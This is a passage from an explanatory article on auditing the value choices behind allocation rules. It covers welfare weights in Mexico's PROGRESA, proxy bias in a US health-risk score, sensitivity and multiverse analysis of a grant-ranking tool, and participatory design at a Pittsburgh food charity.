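PROGRESA started in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they saw a doctor regularly or kept their children in school. The evaluation covered 506 villages. The government picked 320 of them at random to start in summer 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000.

Within each village, a poverty score determined who was eligible. Officials first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person. They then built the score to match this classification as closely as possible, using characteristics such as housing materials, occupation and family structure.

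The audit uses data on 7,767 households with at least one child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16. Among eligible households, the programme raised consumption by about 16% on average and cut sick days by 0.165 per young child per month. It had almost no effect on missed school days. Indigenous households gained more than others, especially in consumption.

The table gives the welfare weights on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means a characteristic makes no difference. The 2003 column comes from the revised score, and the last column comes from a survey of 429 Mexican residents that the researchers ran in 2023.

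| Characteristic | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each additional household member | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the household head's age | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Before any adjustment for gains, the 1999 figure for indigenous households is 0.606 on a logarithmic scale. VoxDev describes this as ranking them about 60% higher than other households, though the exact conversion is 83%. After the researchers accounted for how much more indigenous households gained, the figure fell to −0.174, a weight about 16% lower than for other households. Björkegren and colleagues conclude, fairly cautiously, that PROGRESA did not give indigenous households a higher welfare weight.

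Most of the other weights favour the households one would expect in an anti-poverty programme. Each additional household member raises the weight by 11%, and the weight falls by more than half if the household head finished middle school. A household with half the income of another has a weight 14% higher. This figure isn't comparable with the factor of 2.46 in HM Treasury's formula, because the audit measures consumption gains in logs, so an extra peso already counts for more in a household that consumes less.

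The estimated weight on consumption is high, at 6.07 when the constant a is 1. The researchers attribute about 55% of the programme's average value to the transfer itself, 45% to higher consumption, and less than 1% to health and schooling, even though official documents stressed children's health and education. Small effects can produce a small share, as can small weights, and the trial found hardly any effect on attendance. The health weight is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.56, so we can't tell from the data whether the ranking put a positive weight on better health.

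The consumption weight also has an unusual meaning, because families choose how to spend the money. If officials had valued those choices exactly as the families did, they would have cared about how much the transfer eased a family's budget, and b would be zero for anything the family chose. A positive b means that the ranking puts more weight on extra consumption than the families would, which economists call paternalism. VoxDev suggests that designers may have worried that parents weren't spending enough on their children, and so favoured households that would spend the transfer instead of saving it.

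### Did Mexicans agree?

In the 2023 survey, residents said which households should get priority and worked through lists of trade-offs designed to find the point at which they were indifferent between two options. Björkegren and colleagues describe the answers as similar to the values implied by the programme. Several weights have the same direction, since residents also favoured households with less education and, less certainly, poorer and larger ones, but the sizes differ. Residents would lower the weight of a household with an educated head by about 6%, compared with 52% under the 1999 score.

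Residents gave indigenous households about 7% more weight, while the 1999 score implied less. The 2003 score almost matches the residents on both indigenous status and income. But opinions may have changed in the 24 years between the 1999 score and the survey, so the survey can't show that the 1999 score went against what Mexicans wanted at the time.

A ranking built from the residents' answers would move indigenous households much further up the list. But average consumption would be only about 1.4% higher than under the actual score, and missed school days would fall from 0.169 to 0.162 per child. An official who compared the two rankings by their average results could easily conclude that the choice hardly mattered, even though many families would gain or lose a transfer.

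### How firm is the finding on indigenous households?

The 95% confidence interval for the indigenous weight runs from −0.225 to −0.042, so in the main analysis the weight is lower than for other households. But the sign depends on the analyst's choices. The weight was positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logs, and also when they used only the yes-or-no eligibility decision instead of the full ranking. In both cases it was still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the raw ranking would suggest. Larger gains probably explain much of the priority these households received.

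The paper's earlier versions show how much such choices matter. The 2022 working paper said that indigenous households had in fact received a lower welfare weight, but the published abstract no longer makes that claim. The working paper used machine learning to estimate who gained most, while the published version uses ordinary regression for its main results and machine learning as a check.

A year before that, the same economists had reached the opposite conclusion. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2021), in *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*, estimated that indigenous households gained less than others, so their priority implied a higher welfare weight. The estimate was 0.116 with a standard error of 0.099, too imprecise to rule out zero. This draft used data from the same trial, but it included households without children, measured consumption in pesos and used a different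 formula for the weights. It estimated the gains with a causal forest, a method that combines many decision trees to find who benefits most. Indigenous status played no measurable part in the forest's predictions, whereas in the published regression it is a significant predictor of consumption gains. (The published paper reports that causal forests now give similar results to its regression.)

The finding on ethnicity also depends on the consumption weight, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the transfer raises log consumption by 0.30 in indigenous households and by 0.05 in others (both numbers are invented). With a consumption weight of 6.07, the gains are worth 1 + 6.07 × 0.30 = 2.82 and 1 + 6.07 × 0.05 = 1.30, so an indigenous household's gain is worth 2.16 times as much. Dividing the 83% higher priority by this ratio gives indigenous households a welfare weight of 1.83 / 2.16 = 0.85,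 lower than that of other households. With a consumption weight of 1, the gains are worth 1.30 and 1.05, and the same division gives a welfare weight of 1.48. When the researchers imposed small outcome weights of this kind on the real data, the indigenous weight turned positive.

The high consumption weight could be misleading. Officials may have favoured needy families in ways the data don't record, and needy families may also spend more of a grant on food. The weight would then reflect officials' efforts to reach the neediest rather than an interest in raising consumption. Björkegren and colleagues describe this risk and advise including in the welfare weights any characteristic that might indicate need.

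### When the weights are nobody's values

PROGRESA's score predicted poverty. Schooling helps predict income, which is enough to explain why it lowered a household's rank. No official had to decide that finishing middle school should halve a family's weight, so the weight of −0.727 is consistent with the score but is poor evidence of what anyone believed.

Leaving out a characteristic can also change what the weights seem to mean. If officials discriminate by race and the analyst doesn't include race, the audit may show a preference about income instead, because income and race are correlated. The audit also assumes that any outcome it doesn't measure is either unaffected or of no value to officials, yet other researchers have found that PROGRESA families invested some of the money for the long term.

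An auditor can also mistake officials' factual errors for their values. Suppose officials count two groups equally and rank the first higher because they believe it gains 6 from a programme and the second gains 4. A trial later shows that the first group gains only 3, so an auditor calculates that the officials must count its members at least a third more than the others. Björkegren and colleagues consider this useful, because officials who are surprised by the implied weight can change the rule. It is less helpful for holding officials accountable, because an error and a deliberate preference would produce the same ranking. To distinguish them, an auditor would need records of what the officials expected.

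The method also needs evidence about people on both sides of the cutoff. The 2021 draft lists this as a requirement, but PROGRESA's trial measured the effect of the transfer only on eligible households. For the published audit, the researchers estimated effects from 6,784 potentially eligible households and assumed the same patterns held for the rest. Leaving out the ineligible households gave similar results, but that can't confirm what those households would have gained. Families also shared money with their neighbours. The trial data could be used to estimate the average effect on neighbours, but not whether it differed between, say, indigenous and other recipients.

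Many contested rules have never been tested in a randomized trial. Nobody assigned Boston's school start times at random, and allocating kidneys that way would be hard to defend. An auditor could estimate the gains with a simulation, but the resulting weights would depend on the simulation's assumptions. In VoxDev's example of a proposed vaccine allocation, a local charity that wanted to audit the proposal would first have to find credible estimates of how much the vaccine helps different groups. The data and code for PROGRESA are public, so a critic can rerun that audit with other assumptions.

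### The weights behind a tax schedule

Economists worked backwards in this way from income taxes long before anyone tried it on poverty scores. *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) used all US income tax returns for 2012 to find the welfare weights that would make the existing tax schedule the best one available.

The calculation starts with the cost to the government of making people at each income level one dollar better off. That cost would be one dollar if nobody changed their behaviour. But a tax cut for high earners leads them to earn more and pay tax on the extra income, so a dollar of benefit to them costs only about $0.65. A dollar of benefit to low earners, through a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to get more of the credit.

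Taking a dollar of benefit from the rich therefore saves $0.65, which pays for about $0.57 of benefit to the poor. The schedule is the best choice only if the government values a poor person's dollar at 1.15 divided by 0.65, or about 1.77, times a rich person's. A government with a higher ratio would want to shift more money to the poor, and one with a lower ratio would want to shift money to the rich.

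A ratio of 1.77 is small for the distance between the bottom and the top of the American income distribution. HM Treasury's formula would give one person 1.77 times another's weight if the other had only about 1.55 times as much income. Freeman and Groom's estimate, which assumed that British tax rates were set to impose equal sacrifice, also implied that the value of a pound falls much faster as income rises. Hendren instead assumed that the government had weighed the costs of changing the tax schedule. The countries differ too, but the different assumptions about lawmakers' aims probably explain a good part of the gap.

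Hendren mainly uses the weights as prices, which avoids guessing what Congress wanted. Suppose a project would make poor people $1 better off and cost rich people $1.50. It fails an unweighted analysis but passes with Hendren's weights, because the tax system would need to take about $1.77 from the rich to do the same for the poor. A project that cost the rich $2 would fail. Someone who wanted more redistribution could still accept that taxes would be the cheaper way to get it.

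Reading the weights as values is more doubtful. Lockwood and Weinzierl, in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, made the same kind of inference for American taxes from 1979 to 2010. They argue that the results either undermine the moral relevance of the approach or conflict with assumptions economists usually make when evaluating welfare. Tax law is also a compromise among many people with different aims, so the weights that fit it may not be ones any of them would defend.

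A tax schedule is useful to an auditor because its brackets are public. But the usual calculation produces weights for only one characteristic, income, and considers only one outcome, the money people have left to spend. Björkegren and colleagues extended the idea to several characteristics and outcomes at once, so they need much more evidence about who gains.

### Targeting by need or by impact

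The same evidence on gains can help someone choose a rule instead of auditing one. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) uses a charity's cash transfers in Kenya to compare targeting the most deprived households with targeting those that would benefit most, which are not always the same households. The researchers conclude that, under standard welfare criteria, targeting by deprivation alone is a poor choice there unless the planner has extremely redistributive preferences.

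For example, suppose a very poor household consumes 50 units a month and would gain 10 from a transfer, while a slightly less poor one consumes 80 and would gain 25. Choosing the poorer household makes sense only if each unit it gains counts more than 2.5 times as much. If the weights follow the usual income formula, with consumption standing in for income, η has to be above about 1.95, well above the 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommended.

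In an earlier version of the study, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) found that a planner who used simpler prediction models, including ordinary regression, could reach different conclusions about whom to target. A value audit depends on the same kind of prediction, so its conclusions might also change with the model. The reversal between the PROGRESA drafts suggests that this can happen.

An outsider auditing a charity that targeted by need alone would probably infer that it gives the poorest households a very high weight. The staff might value those households that highly, or they might never have measured who gains most.

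## What can an auditor test with access to the tool?

With access to the tool, an auditor no longer has to infer the weights from the finished rule, but can read them, ask staff why they chose them, change one and run the tool again. The aim is to find out which of the many choices decided the result. A thorough audit has six steps:

1. List every value choice, who made it and the reason they gave.
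2. Check each proxy against the thing it stands for.
3. Vary the weights and record the switching values.
4. Rerun the tool with another welfare function, constraint or time horizon.
5. Work out who gains and loses under each rule on the Pareto frontier.
6. Report which choices changed the result and which made no difference.

### A rule for repair grants

Suppose a city uses a tool to write the rule that decides which homes get repair grants first. The tool has narrowed the options to three rules. It scores each from 0 to 10 on health, savings on energy bills and speed, then adds up the scores with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

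| Homes served first | Health | Bills | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with complaints about damp | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.4 |
| The coldest | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Those where builders can start at once | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 |

The complaints rule wins easily. The auditor's list of choices might look like this:

| Choice | Setting | Who made it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Council committee | Minutes of one meeting |
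| Measure of health | Past complaints about damp | Contractor | The data were available |
| Way of combining scores | Weighted sum | Software default | None |
| Time horizon for savings | 20 years | Contractor | None |
| Minimum speed | None | Nobody | None |

The gaps in the last column are themselves findings. To fill in the rest, the auditor has to ask about more than "values", because staff may not think of a default as a choice. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) separates choices that designers made after comparing alternatives from those they made out of habit, such as putting income on a logarithmic scale because that is standard practice. A third kind is choices that nobody recognised as choices, such as moving a cutoff later because money ran short.

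The list will never be complete. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* argues that even a superhuman engineer couldn't build a value-free algorithm for real decisions. Data always fit more than one conclusion, so designers must make further assumptions to choose one, and Johnson thinks social and ethical values inevitably shape some of those assumptions. If that is right, no auditor can certify a tool as free of values. But many assumptions make no difference to who gets a grant, and the later steps help identify which ones.

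### Checking a proxy

The best-known audit of a proxy is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full text in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The researchers studied the American health-risk score described earlier, which predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. They had access to the scores, the data behind them and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

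The researchers compared patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

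Cost was a poor proxy. On average across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide for organisations, that no basic check can detect a wrong target. Someone has to write down what the tool should ideally predict and compare that with what it actually predicts. In their example, a team leader describes the algorithm as a "risk engine", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts costs.

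Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The new target still involves value choices, since a count of conditions gives a mild condition the same weight as a disabling one. Health systems also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care, and changing the target doesn't test that assumption.

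An auditor can test other targets using only part of a database. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

In the grants example, the measure of health is circular because it uses complaints to measure need, which favours a rule that puts complainers first. Suppose the auditor sends inspectors to a random sample of homes, and they find damp in many cold flats whose tenants never complained because they were afraid of their landlords. The health score of the complaints rule falls from 8 to 6, and that of the coldest-first rule rises from 5 to 7, so the coldest-first rule now has the higher overall score, 6.7 to 6.6.

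### Varying the weights

To find a switching value, the auditor raises one weight, shrinks the others in proportion and notes where the winner changes. With the original health scores, the complaints rule would keep winning until the weight on bills rose from 0.30 to 0.72, or until the weight on speed rose to 0.76. No change to the health weight alone would make it lose. The complaints rule wins under 85% of all possible combinations of weights.

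With the corrected scores, the new winner is much less secure. If h, e and s are the weights on health, bills and speed, the complaints rule's lead over the coldest-first rule is:

(6 − 7)h + (7 − 8)e + (7 − 5)s = 2s − h − e = 3s − 1

Because the weights add up to 1, the coldest-first rule wins only while the weight on speed is below one third. The committee set that weight at 0.30. The coldest-first rule wins in 56% of all combinations of weights, the complaints rule in 33% and the builders-ready rule in 11%. An auditor who had varied the weights without checking the proxy would have called the complaints rule robust.

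The percentages treat every combination as equally likely, including many that nobody would defend. Asking each committee member for a weight on speed would be more useful. If the answers range from 0.1 to 0.25, the members can all support the coldest-first rule despite their disagreement. If they range from 0.2 to 0.5, the members need to discuss speed. They don't need to discuss how to weigh health against bills, because under the formula, moving weight between those two never changes which of the leading rules wins.

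In real indices, an indicator's weight often affects the result less than people expect. *Ratings and Rankings* finds that correlations between indicators usually prevent developers from giving each one its stated importance by changing the weights alone. A published weight of 0.4 is therefore poor evidence that a criterion accounts for 40% of the result.

Statisticians developed much of this kind of testing for indices that rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls weights "essentially value judgements" and notes that weighting every indicator equally is also a choice of weights. Its main example is the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, such as patents and years of schooling. The analysts recalculated the index for 23 countries many times, each time randomly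 choosing how to rescale the data, which indicator to leave out (if any), how to combine the indicators, how to set the weights and which of 20 experts would supply them.

On average, countries moved almost three places from their original rank. To see how much one choice mattered, the analysts grouped the runs by the option used, took the average movement in each group and calculated:

Share due to the choice = variance of the group averages / variance across all runs

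| Choice | Share on its own | Share including its interactions with other choices |
|---|---|---|
| How to combine the indicators | 25% | 43% |
| Which indicator to leave out | 15% | 44% |
| Which expert's weights to use | 7% | 40% |
| Method of setting weights | 4% | 33% |
| How to rescale the data | 0% | 1% |

(The last column adds up to more than 100% because choices share their interactions.)

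How the indicators were combined mattered so much because adding lets a strong result make up for a weak one. A country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total as one that scores 6 four times. If the index multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root, the first country gets 2.14 and the second gets 6. With equal weights throughout, South Korea came 5th when the analysts added the indicators and 16th when they multiplied them.

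These shares depend on which alternatives the analysts allowed. When they assumed that everyone had agreed on adding, the rankings became much steadier, and the weights and the choice of expert became the largest sources of change. An audit report should therefore state both what the auditor varied and how much the result changed.

### Rerunning the tool with other choices

For the grants, the auditor could use the corrected health scores and the committee's weights but multiply the scores instead of adding them, judge each rule by its worst score, or require a speed score of at least 6. The auditor could also count savings for 10 years instead of 20, which would lower the coldest-first rule's bills score from 8 to 6 if its savings arrive late and the other rules' savings arrive early.

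| Version | Coldest first | Complaints first | Builders ready | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.5 | Coldest |
| Multiply | 6.59 | 6.58 | 5.27 | Coldest, just |
| Worst score | 5 | 6 | 4 | Complaints |
| Minimum speed of 6 | Excluded | 6.6 | 5.5 | Complaints |
| 10-year horizon | 6.1 | 6.6 | 5.5 | Complaints |

The time horizon, which the contractor set without giving a reason, affects the outcome as much as anything the committee voted on.

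Changing one choice at a time can miss effects that appear only when two change together. A multiverse analysis, a method Simson and colleagues adapted from psychology, runs every combination of choices. For the grants, there are two measures of health, three ways of combining scores, two horizons, the speed minimum on or off, and 66 sets of weights (in steps of 0.1). That makes 1,584 runs, which an ordinary computer could finish in seconds.

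Simson and colleagues ran a much larger analysis on models that predict whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as which characteristics to include and where to put the cutoff, gave 61,440 combinations. The researchers measured unfairness as the largest gap between racial groups in either how often the model correctly predicts coverage for people who have it or how often it wrongly predicts coverage for people who don't. The measure runs from 0, meaning no gap, to 1, the worst possible.

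The results covered the whole range from 0 to 1, and unfairness had little to do with how well a model predicted. The most influential choice was how to split the data into training and test sets, which few committees would ever discuss. It explained 37.5% of the variation on its own, and its interaction with the cutoff explained another 31.3%. The researchers don't claim that the same choices matter elsewhere. They found that testing a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the important choices, so an auditor with little computing power can still use the method.

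The researchers then kept the models the same and changed only the evaluation. An evaluator can compare each racial group separately or combine all minorities, leave out small groups, and test on everyone or only on some people, such as those in Los Angeles. These options gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. Scores could range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), and for 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model scored 1 on the researchers' standard evaluation and 0 on another.

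Some of this spread probably comes from very small groups. The smallest made up about 0.01% of the data, and a rate calculated from a few people can easily be 0 or 1. The researchers also included practices they strongly discourage, such as dropping minority groups from the test. The range therefore shows how much someone could gain by choosing the evaluation after seeing the scores, which the researchers call "fairness hacking", and not how far apart two careful evaluators would be.

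### Who gains along the frontier?

All three grant rules are on the Pareto frontier, but their scores don't show who gains and who loses under each. Suppose that out of every 1,000 grants, the coldest-first rule would give 700 to tenants, the complaints rule 450 and the builders-ready rule 200, with the rest going to homeowners. Raising the weight on speed from 0.30 to 0.34 would move 250 of those grants from tenants to homeowners. A councillor may well have an opinion about that shift, even without one about the change in the weight.

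With more options, the auditor also has to ask how the tool found the frontier. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, compares two kinds of search. In a "biased" search, the designer sets priorities first, as weights or limits, and the program looks for the single best solution under them. An "unbiased" search maps the frontier without priorities and leaves the choice until afterwards. (The words describe only whether priorities guide the search.)

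Champion argues that biased and unbiased searches both reliably find solutions on the frontier, so designers need some reason beyond finding good trade-offs to choose between them. In one comparison, which aimed to predict salaries accurately while limiting disparities, the unbiased method did better on parts of the frontier for gender disparities, and the biased method did better on parts of it for racial disparities. A biased search is usually quicker if designers want one solution. An unbiased search gives finer control over the trade-off, maps the whole frontier more efficiently and adapts more easily to new data.

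The choice between speed and precision matters morally when it affects which options people get to see, though Champion doesn't insist that either is a moral value. Suppose three rules score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two criteria. The third is on the frontier, since neither of the others beats it on both criteria. But with any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme rules scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4. A search that varies the weights will therefore never find the compromise, and neither will an auditor who tests the tool only by varying them.

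Champion's evidence is weaker for problems where the frontier has dents like this. In the experiments she cites, the researchers couldn't get the biased method to produce frontiers good enough to compare, so the choice may sometimes be technical after all.

The final report on the grants could be short. It would say that the measure of health, the weight on speed, the time horizon and the lack of a minimum speed can each change which rule wins, but that the balance between health and bills can't change which of the two leading rules wins. It should also say that nobody gave a reason for the time horizon.

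### Who chooses the auditor?

An organisation can audit itself. The playbook's procedure is to list all the algorithms in use, screen each for bias, retrain or suspend the biased ones, and set up structures to prevent new problems. It recommends that a senior executive lead this work with a diverse committee from inside and outside the organisation. An executive can get the data and has the power to switch a tool off, which an outside critic usually lacks.

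The weakness is that the organisation also defines the ideal target. A hospital that chose avoidable spending as its ideal target could pass its own test while sick patients with low bills went without help. Obermeyer and colleagues advise including patients and people from the groups under study, but an executive can still overrule them.

Hiring an outside firm solves only part of the problem if the organisation picks and pays the firm. When there are 28 ways to evaluate one model, a client can get a favourable result from an honest auditor whose usual method happens to suit the tool. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the results of all the evaluations. The client and the auditor could also agree on the tests before anyone sees a score, and the council or a regulator could choose the firm. A civil liberties group can audit a tool without being hired, and the one that audited Allegheny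 County's tool could criticise it freely.

State audit offices are more independent than hired firms and often have legal powers to obtain documents. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements on matters such as governance, privacy and security. The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 framework for auditing AI covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. An office using such a framework can find out whether an agency recorded its objective and checked its data, but not whether the weights are acceptable.

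The law may also limit what an audit office can question. In Britain, the National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the National Audit Office a right to documents and explanations, but no right to question the merits of a department's policy objectives. The office could probably still publish a switching value, because an auditor can report that a slightly higher weight on speed would take 250 grants from tenants without judging whether that would be right.

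### What access does an audit need?

Each test needs a different kind of access. Anyone with the weights and each option's scores can calculate switching values on a spreadsheet. Changing the horizon or the way of combining scores requires a working copy of the tool, or enough documentation to rebuild it. To find out why someone chose a setting, the auditor needs records and staff who are free to talk.

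Checking a proxy is the hardest test, because the evidence is often outside the tool. The researchers who audited the health-risk score needed patients' medical records, and the grants auditor needed inspectors to visit homes where nobody had complained. If a company opened its code but withheld data on what later happened to people, this test would be impossible. Companies often keep both private, and the 2019 study notes that this is why researchers usually have to work from outside.

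Even with full access, an auditor can't settle every dispute about values. The auditor can say that a choice breaks the law, contradicts another choice or fails to serve the tool's stated purpose. The researchers could fault the health-risk score on the third ground because its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. If the developers had said they wanted to find expensive patients, the same data would have shown that the tool worked. Critics would then have had to argue that the aim was wrong, and comparing scores with chronic conditions could not have settled that argument.

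## What happens when the people affected help set the objective?

The people affected by a tool could help write its objective instead of arguing about it afterwards. Researchers have tried this with a food charity, an investment game and a set of policies on AI in the news. Others have worked out the possible drawbacks in theory.

### A food charity whose models vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and caterers. Its dispatchers match each donation to an organisation such as a food pantry, and volunteers drive it there. A dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how to balance need against driving distance.

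*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work on this with 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. Nearly all were white. The participants included someone from an animal shelter, but not the people who eat the food. The researchers explain that clients rarely know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them.

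Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients. The pairs differed on factors such as travel time, local poverty, the number of clients and how recently the organisation had received food. A program learned from the answers how much weight the person gave each of eight factors, and it scored recipients by the weighted sum. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule.

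The way people were asked affected which values they expressed. One staff member stressed poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she judged pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the version based on the pairs. A man from a recipient organisation kept his handwritten rule over a learned model, although the rule predicted 76% of his choices on a fresh set of pairs and the model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case reactions. An organiser who offers only one of these methods therefore influences which values people express.

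### How the votes add up

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the available recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three recipients, each ranking gives 2 points to the first recipient, 1 to the second and 0 to the third.

The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought this should depend on the group's role. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Most participants, including the donors, gave donors the least. There are three staff and eight recipient organisations, so each member of staff has about 15% of the votes and each recipient organisation has 3%.

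These shares can decide who gets the food. Suppose the groups rank a nearby pantry, a pantry in a very poor area and a shelter like this:

| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Poor-area pantry |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Poor-area pantry | Shelter | Nearby pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Poor-area pantry | Nearby pantry | Shelter |
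| Donors | 11 | Poor-area pantry | Shelter | Nearby pantry |

The nearby pantry wins with 111 points, against 108 for the poor-area pantry and 81 for the shelter. If each group had 25 votes, the poor-area pantry would win with 150 points, against 75 for each of the others.

The result also depends on the voting rule. If the shelter is closed that day, only the two pantries are left and the one in the poor area wins 54 to 46, although nobody has changed their mind about either. In the real design, a dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice, so they can correct an odd result.

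### What changed at the charity

Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets all) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

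The food went to poorer areas and the trips got shorter, so the dispatchers could have done better on both measures at once. They hadn't, partly because the dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from participation. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so almost any method that broke the dispatchers' habits would have spread the food more evenly. The researchers didn't compare the participants' weights with weights that the staff or an engineer had chosen alone. A simple test would be to run the same donations through only the three staff models.

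In interviews, participants said that involving several groups made both the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Eight came to see the charity more favorably, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave less weight than she did to poverty, income and access to food, though she still thought the algorithm was fair. Her loss of trust doesn't mean the exercise failed, since she had learned something true about the staff's priorities. The staff, who had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, learned that some cared just as much about need.

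The interviews probably give too favorable a picture. Eight of the 23 participants left before the final sessions, and the interviewers came from the team that built the system. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a reason that wouldn't apply to anyone who had never met them.

Lee and colleagues think participants could hardly manipulate the system, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. This argument is less convincing for recipient organisations, whose size and location stay the same from one donation to the next. One participating pantry served 500 people a month in an area with 5% poverty. It would benefit every time if the model gave more weight to size and less to poverty, although with 3 votes out of 100 it couldn't gain much.

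### What can a shared objective cost?

Someone in charge of a budget may worry that participants will choose an objective that wastes resources. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) proves limits on that waste for one kind of problem, dividing goods among people who dislike inequality.

In the standard approach, the designer maximises the sum of what people gain from their own shares. In the participatory one, people also report how much they dislike inequality, and the program maximises the sum of:

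vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (gap to people who have more) − βᵢ × (gap to people who have less)

Here u is the person's welfare from their own share, α is how much they dislike being behind and β is how much they dislike being ahead. With more than two people, the formula adds up the gaps and divides by the number of other people.

Suppose a council has nine hours of home care to divide between two people, Carla and Dev. Carla gains 5 units of welfare from each hour and Dev gains 4. Carla's β is 0.1 and Dev's α is 0.2, so when Carla is ahead, each unit of the gap between them subtracts 0.3 from the total.

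| | All nine hours to Carla | Four to Carla, five to Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Carla's welfare | 45 | 20 |
| Dev's welfare | 0 | 20 |
| Standard total | 45 | 40 |
| Total after subtracting dislike of inequality | 31.5 | 40 |

The standard approach selects the first column and the participatory approach selects the second. Switching from the first to the second lowers the standard measure by 5 units and raises the participatory one by 8.5. Moving an hour to Dev lowers the standard total by 1 and narrows the gap by 9, so it raises the participatory measure only if α + β exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11. Below that value, asking people about inequality would not change the choice.

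Shirali and colleagues prove that the largest possible loss grows roughly in line with people's dislike of inequality. For two people with a combined dislike of 0.3, the largest loss is 46% of the standard total. It doesn't rise towards 100% as more people join, and would still be 46% in a very large group where everyone had an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1. By contrast, under a strict rule that nobody may prefer someone else's share, a large group can lose nearly the whole total.

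The gain can be many times larger than the loss. If Dev gained 4.99 units from each hour instead of 4, sharing the hours would lower the standard measure by about 0.05 and raise the other by about 13.5.

These proofs give a cautious official a limit on how much could be lost by experimenting with participation. They can't show that the participatory objective is better. The participatory allocation is by definition the best one on the participatory measure, just as the standard allocation is on the standard measure, so the gain can never be negative.

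One person can lose far more than the group does. Carla goes from 45 units to 20, and if 100 people valued the care almost equally, the person who would have received all of it could end up with about a hundredth as much. The researchers suggest that the fault may lie with the standard allocation, and that is a reasonable view when the standard allocation gives everything to one person. But Carla's own view hardly matters, because Dev's 0.2 would be enough to move the hours even if she didn't mind being ahead at all.

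Dev also has a reason to exaggerate. If he didn't mind being behind, he would get no care by answering truthfully and five hours by claiming 0.2. The paper shows that charging people for the effect of their answers on others would remove this incentive, but a council could hardly do that with home care.

Participants can choose only from the objectives on the designer's list. Carla and Dev can say how much they dislike inequality, but not that the care should go to whoever is more ill. The designer also decides to add up everyone's values with equal weight. The paper is theoretical, so it can't show how real people would answer these questions or whether they would understand them.

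### A planner trained to win votes

A tool can also let people vote on the rules, so nobody has to describe their values. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to design rules that players would vote for.

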